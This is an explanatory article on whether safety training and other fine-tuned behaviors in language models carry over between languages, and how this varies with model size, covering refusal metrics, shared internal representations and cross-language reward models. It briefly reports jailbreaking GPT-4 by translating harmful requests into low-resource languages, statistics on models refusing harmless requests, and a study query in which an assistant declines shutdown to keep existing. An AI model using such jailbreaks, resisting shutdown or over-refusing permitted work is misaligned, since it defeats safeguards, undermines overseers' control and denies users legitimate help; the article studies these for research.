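# Whether behaviors and safety training learned in one language carry over to others, and how this depends on model size

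## Training in one language and testing in another

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one fragment at a time. Most of these models can read and write dozens of languages, but developers mostly use English examples to teach them behaviors such as following instructions, avoiding insults, and refusing dangerous requests. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a model trained on a behavior in only one language also shows it in another. The language of the training examples is the source language, and the language of the test is the target language. A test is zero-shot if the model was given no training examples of the task in the target language.

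How far safety training carries over between languages matters to anyone who uses a model in Zulu or Bengali. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Yong and colleagues got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 by translating harmful requests into languages with little text online. Translation alone seldom worked on the newer models in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026). Testing a model in a second language is also one of the few ways to find out what it learned from training in the first. The result may depend on model size. Larger models appear to represent more concepts in a form that languages share, and if so, their training in one language should carry over more to others.

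### How a model gets its behavior

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Nobody labels this text or marks which sentences are translations of each other. English usually dominates, and other languages appear in whatever amounts are available. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question, since on the web one question is often followed by another.

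Fine-tuning supplies the disposition. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out what became the standard recipe in their account of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. It has three steps:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, contractors write good answers to prompts, about 13,000 prompts in this case, and the model trains on reproducing them.
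2. Contractors then rank between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, trains on these rankings until it can give any answer a single score. If two answers differ in score by *d*, the reward model in effect puts the chance that a person prefers the higher one at 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A difference of 0 is a coin toss, and a difference of 2 means about 88%.
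3. In reinforcement learning, the model answers some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the parameters toward answers that score well. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from where the first step left it.

All this is cheap next to pretraining. The largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing to fine-tune, where pretraining had taken 3,640.

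A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not need a separate reward model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) uses DPO to train refusals. Each training example has a harmful request, a "chosen" answer that refuses and a "rejected" answer that complies. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

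Most of the data for these steps is in English. Ouyang and colleagues ran a language detector over their roughly 110,000 prompts, and it classified about 96% as English, though they thought the true share might be 99% or more. The remaining prompts were spread over at least 20 languages, including Spanish and Tibetan. Safety data is also mostly in English, though slightly less so. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English.

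### Two rules that fit the same examples

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines a request because fulfilling it could cause harm. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as requiring the model both to recognize the malicious intent behind the request and to decline to engage. The first condition is easy to overlook because a model that doesn't understand a request won't carry it out either. Models also have to be trained to refuse. The contractors who trained InstructGPT put helpfulness first, and the model followed most harmful instructions.

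Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand English requests for help with crimes, each paired with a refusal. At least two rules fit these examples perfectly: "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English". Both rules require a refusal in every example, so the data provides no evidence for one over the other. Adding a million more English examples of the same kind would not change this.

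The rules produce different behavior only when a harmful request is in another language. If the request is in Zulu, a model that follows the first rule refuses. The second rule doesn't cover Zulu, so a model that follows it behaves as it did before the fine-tuning, which probably means it tries to help.

If the model refuses in Zulu, the English-only rule is out as a description of that model. Other narrow rules may survive, such as "refuse harmful requests in any language with plenty of pretraining text", and a test in German would eliminate fewer of these than a test in Zulu. Real results are also seldom this clean. A model might refuse 95 harmful requests out of 100 in English and 60 in Zulu, which neither rule predicts. Still, the example makes one thing plain. Whatever tips a model toward the broad rule cannot lie in the English examples themselves, and the obvious place to look is what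 the model brought with it from pretraining. (The same ambiguity would arise for a learned goal as for a learned habit, which is part of why these tests interest people who study what future AI systems might pursue.)

### Where the question came from

The first strong evidence of transfer came from models that label text rather than write it. Multilingual BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder, which turns a passage into internal activity that a small added component can classify. It was pretrained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, with no signal linking a sentence to its translation. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned it to tag words as nouns, verbs and so on. After training in English, it correctly tagged 96.8% of English words, 87.1% of Bulgarian words and 49.4% of Japanese words. They suspect word order explains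 the weaker Japanese result, since Bulgarian orders subject, verb and object as English does and Japanese does not. After training in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, the model reached 91% in Hindi without having seen a single tagged word in Hindi's script, so shared spelling cannot explain the transfer. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, found transfer competitive with the best earlier methods on five tasks covering 39 languages. Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, located part of the cause by erasing what selected layers had learned in pretraining, fine-tuning the model on English grammar and testing it again. Erasing the two lowest layers lowered the score by 0.96 points in English but by an average of 15.77 points in other languages. Erasing the two highest barely changed the score in either case, which suggests that transfer depends on what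 the lower layers learn in pretraining and not on the part of the network that performs the task.

The InstructGPT report extended the question from tagging nouns to following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, the same model before fine-tuning, replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. They took this as a sign that alignment methods could produce the desired behavior on inputs that humans had not directly supervised, and they called for research on how such generalization scales with capability. The evidence was thin. They picked the prompts by hand and did not count how often the model succeeded, and they noted that it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. The French example was also not strictly zero-shot, because French was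 among the languages in the few percent of the data that was not English. Long Ouyang suspected that the model generalized because the training prompts covered such a variety of uses, but he was not sure, according to a write-up by Scale AI (2022), a data-labeling company.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a great deal of text and other material available for training, and a low-resource language has little. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. Urdu has well over a hundred million, but Shen and colleagues list it as low-resource, together with Hausa, Igbo and Maori. Researchers do not agree on where to divide the two groups. Krasnodębska and colleagues, who study only European languages, count Polish and Czech as low-resource, although both have far more training data than Igbo. A result for "low-resource" languages in one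 paper may therefore be weak evidence about the languages in another.

*XTREME* (Hu, Ruder and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark covering 40 languages, used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a rough measure of its resources. On most tasks, multilingual BERT's scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with that number. When a behavior fails to appear in some language, a shortage of text in that language is therefore a natural first explanation. The behavior may have carried over even though the model can't understand the request.

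### What the measures count

Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Other models now do most of the judging. Krasnodębska and colleagues, for example, have two classifiers label each answer and use a third when the two disagree. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and language consistency is the share of answers in the same language as the prompt.

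Researchers measure transfer by how much performance drops between the training language and the test language. Hu and colleagues define the transfer gap as the English score minus the average score in the other languages. Multilingual BERT had an average gap of 21.1 points on their classification and question-answering tasks. Gaps in refusal can be calculated in a similar way. For example, an attack success rate of 2% in English and 30% in Zulu would be a gap of 28 points. A small gap is weak evidence of transfer if the model never learned the behavior in the first place. Shen and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 before any safety training and found that its responses were harmful 77.4% of the time in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones, a gap of only three points.

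A low attack success rate in the target language can also be misleading. The table shows four invented models, each given 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in Zulu. The first three number columns break down the answers to the harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals | Unusable answers | Harmless requests refused | Answers in Zulu, % of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 92 | 3 | 4 | 97 |
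| B | 5 | 12 | 83 | 5 | 88 |
| C | 5 | 94 | 1 | 90 | 96 |
| D | 5 | 91 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

All four models have an attack success rate of 5%, but only model A behaves as the developer hoped. Model B mostly does not understand the requests and produces useless text. Model C refuses nearly every request in Zulu, so it has not carried over the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Model D does make that distinction, but it replies in English, so it is unclear whether it would still refuse if it had to answer in Zulu.

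Shen and colleagues partly fix this by leaving out irrelevant answers and dividing the number of harmful answers by the total of harmful answers and refusals. Model A still scores 5%, but model B's rate rises to 5 out of 17, or 29%. The researchers separately report how often a model gives any relevant answer. Models C and D pass this test, and their problems appear only in the last two columns.

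All of these models are plausible. Failures to understand, like model B's, are common enough that *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, has a category for answers that avoid harm only because they are incoherent, irrelevant or in the wrong language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had rated not harmful, from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% were unusable or declined because of the language rather than the harm. The same four models had a lower average rate of harm in the lower-resource languages than in English (52.7% against 64.3%), but given the audit, this difference is weak evidence of better safety.

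In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, one version of Mistral 7B came close to model C, refusing 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models often refused about half of harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and African languages, but that a larger share of answers was off-target in the African languages. Over-refusal can also vary widely between languages within one model. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the instruction-tuned Olmo refused 47.9% of harmless requests in Czech on safety grounds and 6.5% in Amharic. The Amharic rate may be lower simply because the model reads Amharic poorly and misses words that trigger refusals in Czech. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately because a gap between languages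 could come from a general decline in following instructions.

Model D had the same problem that Ouyang and colleagues had noticed in passing. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured it by running a language detector on every line of a model's answers. An answer passed only if all its lines were in the right language. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, 100% of answers passed in English, 31% in German and none in Korean.

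### Why size is hard to isolate

Scale usually means a model's size in parameters, though it can also mean the amount of training data or computing. Multilingual BERT has 179 million parameters, and the largest InstructGPT has 175 billion, nearly a thousand times as many. Comparing models of different sizes usually can't show whether size itself improves transfer, because bigger models normally differ from smaller ones in other ways that affect the result.

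The amount of training text can affect transfer between languages separately from model size. Among the models that Hu and colleagues tested, XLM was larger than multilingual BERT and learned from the same source, Wikipedia, but its average score was lower (55.7 against 59.8). XLM-R was similar to XLM but trained on more than ten times as much data. It scored 68.2 and cut the average transfer gap to 14.3 points. Someone who compared only multilingual BERT and XLM-R could easily have attributed the improvement to size.

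Models also differ in their fine-tuning, which can outweigh all the other differences. Averaged over 15 languages, Llama 3 70B passed the language test of Marchisio and colleagues 46.0% of the time, while its successor Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size, passed 99.0%. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same contrast between the two 8-billion-parameter versions, and a similar improvement in the older one after tuning it on several languages. Outsiders often cannot check which languages were used in safety training. Shen and colleagues note that Meta did not disclose which languages the safety data for Llama 2 covered, so a refusal in Spanish might be transfer or the direct result of Spanish examples.

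Differences in models' starting scores also complicate the comparison. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on Arabic reading-comprehension questions and tested them in six other languages. The largest model gained 2.3 points on average, an 8-billion-parameter model gained nothing, and one with 120 billion parameters rose from 45.3% to 78.8%. The gains depended on how badly a model had done beforehand, not on its size. Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese are related to Arabic, but the gains in those languages were no greater than the starting scores would predict. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning had mostly taught the models with low starting scores the format of the test. Arabic training therefore did raise scores in other languages,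 but mostly not by transferring reading skill.

Two models of different sizes could have the same attack success rate, one because it refuses harmful requests and the other largely because it fails to understand them. In the audit, only 40.0% of the smaller models' harmless-looking answers were genuine refusals, while for models of 27 to 31 billion parameters, refusal was the largest category in every language.

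Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ only in size. InstructGPT came close in its fine-tuning, which used the same reward-model size for all three model sizes, but Ouyang and colleagues did not measure its behavior in other languages at any size. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) uses a better set of models from BLOOM, an openly available multilingual family. The versions with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters were trained on the same text, for the same number of tokens, or word fragments (about 341 billion), and with the same tokenizer, so differences between them are hard to attribute to anything but size. However, all three are small by current standards, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them to tag words and judge whether one sentence follows from another, not to refuse requests.

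## Shared representations of meaning and their growth with model size

Fine-tuning in English can change a model's Zulu answers only through parameters that both languages use. Suppose a request for help with a burglary produces much the same internal activity in English and in Zulu. Training the model to refuse when that activity occurs should then produce refusals in both languages, even if all the training examples are in English. This is the usual explanation of why a model might learn the broad rule, and researchers can check its premise by comparing the model's internal activity across languages before fine-tuning.

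### What two languages can share

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and the list is often several thousand numbers long. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Two languages share a representation to the extent that words or sentences with the same meaning in both languages have nearby points or activate the same parts of the network.

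The simplest measure is sentence retrieval. A researcher takes perhaps 1,000 English sentences and their Turkish translations, averages the model's activity over each sentence, and counts how often the Turkish sentence closest to an English sentence is its translation. Guessing would be right once in 1,000 tries. Retrieval accuracy also predicts how well training against toxic text carries over to other languages.

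Distances inside a model can mislead, though. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found that the points lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated ones look similar. At the layers where sharing peaked, random pairs had an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. A similarity of 0.95 between a sentence and its translation could therefore mean very little. They tested four measures on 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. One established measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close together in the other. Its scores for the multilingual Qwen3-8B (0.63) and the mostly English OPT-6.7B (0.58) differed only slightly.

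The most reliable measure pools 10,000 tokens from each of ten languages and finds each token's five nearest neighbors. For a given language, *B* is the share of its tokens whose neighbors include tokens from at least three other languages, and *R* is the share of the other languages that appear at least once among its tokens' neighbors. The language's score is 2*BR*/(*B* + *R*), and the model's score is the average over languages. If half of all French tokens have neighbors from at least three other languages, and every other language appears at least once, French scores 0.67.

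A model can have a high score and still represent which language it is processing. Holmström and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the language from the activity at each layer, and it was right at least 96% of the time at every layer of every model. The information needed for an English-only rule is therefore available alongside the shared meaning. Sharing should make it easier for a model to learn to refuse harmful requests in general, but the model could still learn to refuse them only in English.

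### Features and circuits

A neighbor score does not show what the languages have in common, and single neurons reveal little because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the activity *x* at one layer as a constant *b* plus a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary: *x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + …. Each *v* is a fixed direction called a feature, each *f* is that feature's current strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Many features respond to one recognizable thing, such as plural nouns.

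Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, applied this to two models with 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, trained on text that was over 90% English, and Aya 23, built for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as tense or gender, they trained a classifier to detect the concept from the model's middle layer and found the 32 features that influenced the classifier most. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The mostly English Llama 3 shared features across languages about as much as the multilingual Aya 23 did.

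Overlap alone might be a coincidence, so Brinkmann and colleagues also removed features. Deleting every Llama 3 feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the classifiers' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Deleting only the most multilingual quarter of these features cut it to 64%. They then forced a single feature to a high value while the model translated sentences. This often changed the present tense to the past or a singular to a plural, usually without disturbing the rest of the grammar. However, some concepts could not be changed with one feature, the forced values were often well outside the normal range, and some features that strongly affected a classifier barely affected what the model wrote. A model might likewise represent a Zulu request as harmful without this affecting its answer much.

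Their autoencoders were also trained on mostly English text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, warn that such tools need balanced training text, because otherwise their features favor the dominant language. The overlap of up to half may therefore be somewhat overestimated.

Circuit tracing follows features from layer to layer to show how one leads to another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for oppositeness led to features for largeness, while separate features represented the language and determined the output word. Of the 27 features in the multilingual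 groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits.

The interventions are more convincing. The researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time, although the swap needed six times the natural strength. Replacing "small" with "hot" also worked, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer without changing the rest of the computation. But these are hand-picked successes, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case therefore shows that such a circuit can exist, but is weak evidence of how common it is.

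### Comparisons across model sizes

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) is the main source of the claim that larger models share more of their representations across languages. An influence function estimates how adding a given passage to the training data would change a model's output. Roughly, the influence of a passage *z* on a query *q* is *g*_q · *H*⁻¹*g*_z. The vector *g*_z is the direction in which the parameters would move to make the passage more probable, *H*⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and *g*_q is the direction that makes the answer to the query more probable. A large positive value means that learning from the passage also makes the answer more probable.

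For models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, researchers picked out the ten English passages with the most influence on each English query. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and calculated the influence of the same passages again. One query was about water. In another, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to a shutdown, and the assistant declines, saying that it would prefer to continue existing. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew gradually with size and was clear in the largest.

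The experiment covered only two queries, two languages, and ten passages per query at each model size. For the smallest model, the top passages for the shutdown query shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects such as Anglican bishops in colonial America. That overlap disappears when the query is in Korean. For the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The growth in cross-language influence may therefore be mostly a result of larger models connecting texts by theme rather than wording, which Grosse and colleagues also saw within English. Transfer would require connections by theme, but this explanation makes the Korean and Turkish results less of an independent finding than they seem. The models also had not been fine-tuned, and the researchers could search only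 a fraction of the pretraining text.

Lindsey and colleagues measured sharing more broadly. They took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. They calculated overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one. For example, if 1,000 features were active in at least one version and 300 of those were active in both, the overlap would be 30%. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model. The comparison covers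 only two models, which may differ in more than size.

Holmström and colleagues provide a better test because their study includes several model sizes from each of four families. The table gives each model's highest neighbor score across layers.

| Family | Training text | Score by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46 languages | 0.25 (560M), 0.30 (1.1B), 0.32 (1.7B), 0.36 (3B), 0.40 (7.1B) |
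| Qwen3 | 119 languages and dialects | 0.35 (0.6B), 0.54 (1.7B), 0.59 (4B), 0.63 (8B), 0.66 (14B) |
| XGLM | 30 languages | 0.26 (564M), 0.35 (1.7B), 0.39 (2.9B), 0.44 (4.5B), 0.24 (7.5B) |
| OPT | Mostly English | 0.09 (125M), 0.10 (350M), 0.11 (1.3B), 0.13 (2.7B), 0.15 (6.7B) |
| SmolLM3 | Mostly English, about 12% multilingual web text | 0.70 (3B) |

The score rises with each increase in model size, except at the largest XGLM model. All five BLOOM models were trained on the same roughly 350 billion tokens, so their rise from 0.25 to 0.40 nearly isolates the effect of size on sharing. Differences between model families can be larger than differences due to size. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scores about the same as BLOOM with 3 billion, and was trained on roughly a hundred times as much text. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, scores higher than Qwen3 with 14 billion.

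Holmström and colleagues found that models with higher neighbor scores tended to transfer what they learned in English better to other languages. They fine-tuned each of the 21 models on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension, and tested it in up to nine other languages. The correlation between the models' ranking by neighbor score and their ranking by accuracy in those languages was 0.90, or 0.84 after controlling for size. Without the OPT models, it was 0.78. Neighbor score was also the only one of the four measures that passed a test for a relationship within families. The correlation for CKA was 0.14.

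The 0.90 correlation should not be read as a measure of transfer alone, because the accuracy figure does not subtract how well a model did in English, so a model that is better at everything gets a higher one. Some pairs of models also go against the correlation. SmolLM3 shares more across languages than Qwen3-8B but was slightly less accurate (0.65 against 0.67), and XGLM-4.5B shares more than BLOOM-7.1B but scored 0.55 against 0.60. All ten languages have plenty of text, so the correlation may not hold for languages with less, such as Yoruba or Zulu.

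### How sharing forms

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, traced how BLOOM-560M comes to share concepts across languages, using copies of the model saved during pretraining. For each of 200 concepts, such as earthquakes, and each language, they found the 500 neurons whose activity best distinguished sentences containing the concept from sentences without it. Early in pretraining, these sets overlapped little between languages. Eventually, any two languages shared about a sixth of the neurons, with most of the overlap in the middle layers.

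They then gave the model an empty prompt and switched on the 500 earthquake neurons they had found using Spanish text. After 10,000 training steps, neurons found this way mostly produced Spanish text. After 400,000 steps, they mostly produced English text, still about the concept. Neurons found using Swahili text did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any stage.

Riemenschneider and Frank explain this as compression. A model with limited capacity doesn't have room for a separate concept of a house in every language, so it merges them. If so, larger models should share less, but in most families they share more. Perhaps larger models get further through the same process in a given amount of training. Results from BLOOM's two smallest models are at least consistent with that. Holmström and colleagues found that sharing in the version with 1.1 billion parameters jumped between steps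 10,000 and 100,000, while the version with 560 million never made a comparable jump during pretraining. Later instruction tuning did raise the smaller model's neighbor score from 0.25 to 0.37, so fine-tuning can itself bring languages closer together.

Shared representations seem to depend less on translated text than one might expect. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports on four models with 1.4 billion parameters whose training text contained 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% translations. All four developed a partly shared space, including the one with no added translations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language. Their representations still partly lined up, and did so more closely when each model had more training text. However, the paper measured this with CKA, which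 performed poorly in the comparison by Holmström and colleagues. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that even after a researcher has aligned common English words between two separately trained models, their representations of other concepts can still differ.

### Whether the shared space is English

A shared space might be neutral between languages, or it might be based on English. Wendler and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 2 with the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-choosing step to one of its middle layers. According to Harrasse and colleagues, the middle layers favored English words before the later layers shifted to words in the target language. Schut and colleagues (2025) also found a bias toward English, regardless of the input language. The strongest interpretation of these findings is that a model translates a French question into English, works out the answer and translates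 it back.

Harrasse and colleagues tested whether shared representations depend on English by training models on five languages (English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese), with the share of English ranging from 20% to 90%. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across languages, from 0 for a feature active in only one to 1 for a feature equally active in all five. In the models with 12 layers, the scores were low in the first layers, high in the middle and low again at the end, for every mixture. A model trained on equal parts of the other four languages, with no English, had the same pattern, so its shared features can't depend on English.

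The mixture still had an effect, with the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rising from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. These models are very small, with about 178 million parameters, and the pattern did not appear in models with only four layers. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shared space is just translation into English.

Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position, which seems right. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for largeness are multilingual, but they connect more directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Those equivalents depend more on additional, language-specific features. English is the default output language, which would also explain why neurons found using Spanish text ended up producing English, and perhaps why models often answer in English when the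 prompt is in another language.

Shared concepts could help English-only safety training carry over to other languages. But a refusal attached to a shared concept still depends on a Zulu request activating that concept, and language-specific parts of the network process the request and produce the reply. These parts were the weak points in the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained. Arabic did worse than English partly because the tokenizer cut Arabic words into small pieces, which the first few layers had to reassemble, and partly because the features that produce Arabic words in the last layers were weak.

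### Facts that stay in one language

Factual recall is the clearest case of learning that often fails to carry over. A model may answer a question correctly in the language in which it learned the fact but make up an answer in another. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) cites Qi and colleagues (2023) and Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) for the claim that larger models do not solve this problem, even though they generally share more of their representations across languages.

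To find out why, Blum and colleagues trained very small models, with about 2 million parameters, on the dates and places of birth and death of invented people. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages with no words in common except names, places and years. Some events appeared in only one language, while others, called "celebrity" events, appeared in both. Most models could complete almost any fact in the language they had learned it in, even with new wording. Their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, depending heavily on the share of celebrity events.

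Two models that learned the same facts, one with 8% celebrity events and the other with 30%, diverged early in training. Well before a tenth of the way through, the first model had begun to group its representations by language. It came to represent a death in Bern as more similar to a death in Stuttgart in the same language than to a death in Bern in the other language. The second model merged the two languages' representations of Bern and transferred perfectly.

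Blum and colleagues argue that a model separates languages when the language of a text is easy to detect and helps to predict the answer. For example, Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than English text does, so a model that has not yet learned where anyone was born can guess better by using the language of the text. In models trained without celebrity events, accuracy in the other language reached 99% for birth years, which had 20 possible values, but around 9% for cities, which had 100. The researchers also improved transfer without adding celebrity events, by changing the other data so that the models took longer to learn to detect the language. Outside the toy setting, their measure of merged representations correlated with recall across languages in Gemma 2B, an open model from Google.

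Facts may be unusually hard to transfer between languages. Alice Brown's birthplace is a single association that may appear in only one language in a model's training data, while pretraining text in every major language describes crimes and people who refuse to help with them. Refusal is therefore probably more like the circuit for opposites than like a birthplace. But the argument about informative languages could also apply to fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning examples are in English, language doesn't help predict which requests get a refusal. Adding harmless conversations in 20 other languages would make it predictive, because every refusal would be in English. By the logic of these experiments, that mixture would push a model toward the narrow rule of refusing only in English, although the experiments used invented birthplaces and models with 2 million parameters, so the result may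 not hold for a commercial chatbot.

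## Reward models used in languages they were not trained on

A reward model is a fine-tuned language model that learns from examples how to score answers. If all the examples are in English, the accuracy of its scores for Turkish answers shows how well this skill transfers. This matters in practice because human judgments are expensive and few languages have many of them, so a developer with no Turkish judgments might use a reward model trained on English ones.

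### How the scores steer another model

Suppose the source language is English and the target language is Turkish. The procedure has four steps:

1. A multilingual reward model trains on human judgments of English answers.
2. A second model, the writing model, learns the task from Turkish examples.
3. The writing model answers Turkish prompts. The reward model reads the Turkish text and scores it, without ever having seen a judgment of a Turkish answer.
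4. The developer uses the scores either to pick among the answers or to train the writing model further.

Step 3 involves no translation, so the scores can be useful only if the reward model's pretraining included Turkish and the model also detects in Turkish text the features it learned to detect in English answers.

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-*n* selection. The writing model produces *n* answers to one prompt, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Selection doesn't change the writing model's parameters, so it can only return answers the model could already write.

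Reinforcement learning does change the parameters. It looks for the parameters that maximize the average value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β*[log *π*(*y*|*x*) − log *π*₀(*y*|*x*)].

Here *x* is a Turkish prompt, *y* is the writing model's answer, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score. *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the writing model currently gives that answer, and *π*₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability before reinforcement learning began. *β* sets the size of the penalty for drifting from that starting point. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and an answer scores 2. If training has made the answer about 150 times as probable, the difference in logarithms is 5, the penalty is 0.5 and the net value is 1.5. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

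### Summaries in six languages

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested both methods on summarization in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They started from mT5-XL, a multilingual Google model with 3.7 billion parameters, and trained one reward model per language on roughly 8,000 to 14,000 human ratings of summaries as good or bad. They also tested dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and pairs of answers that people had ranked. For dialogue they focused on best-of-*n* because reinforcement learning had little effect on that dataset.

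Their main measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the steered model's answer to the same model's answer without steering. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives win rates for summarization with the best of 64 answers, with a large version of PaLM 2 as the judge. Rows give the language of the reward model, and columns give the language of the summaries.

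| Reward model | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| English | 56.4 | 55.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 58.0 |

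Wu and colleagues found that a reward model trained in one language improved summaries in another in 26 of 30 pairings. All four failures used a Russian or Vietnamese reward model for German or English summaries. How closely two languages were related did not predict whether the pairing worked. The researchers checked over 100 features of grammar and sound, and sharing any one of them made no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests.

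Human raters mostly agreed that transfer helped. The best cross-language result was for English dialogue with a Spanish reward model, where raters preferred the steered model 71.4% of the time. That figure comes from about 100 comparisons, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The English reward model got 67.6% on the same task, so the Spanish one may not have been better. In the other direction, an English reward model barely improved Spanish dialogue (52.0%).

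An alternative is to translate the source-language ratings into the target language and train a new reward model on them. Averaged over the 30 pairings, this gave a win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for using the original reward model directly. The direct method also requires less training, since the same reward model is used for every language.

Step 2 still needs examples in the target language. When Wu and colleagues replaced those examples with machine translations from English, best-of-64 with the English reward model lost to the ordinary fine-tuned model in all five other languages, while reinforcement learning won in four of the five. Part of the loss came from a mismatch in style, because the English examples included different kinds of articles.

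### Why a native reward model had no advantage

In 17 of the 30 pairings, the foreign reward model did better than the native one (trained on ratings in the language of the summaries). Nine of these results are less surprising because they involve either the English reward model, which was trained on by far the most ratings, or Russian summaries, for which every foreign reward model beat the apparently poor Russian one. The two averages are a fairer comparison, since each language counts equally in both as a source and as a target. Native reward models averaged 58.7% and foreign ones 58.8%.

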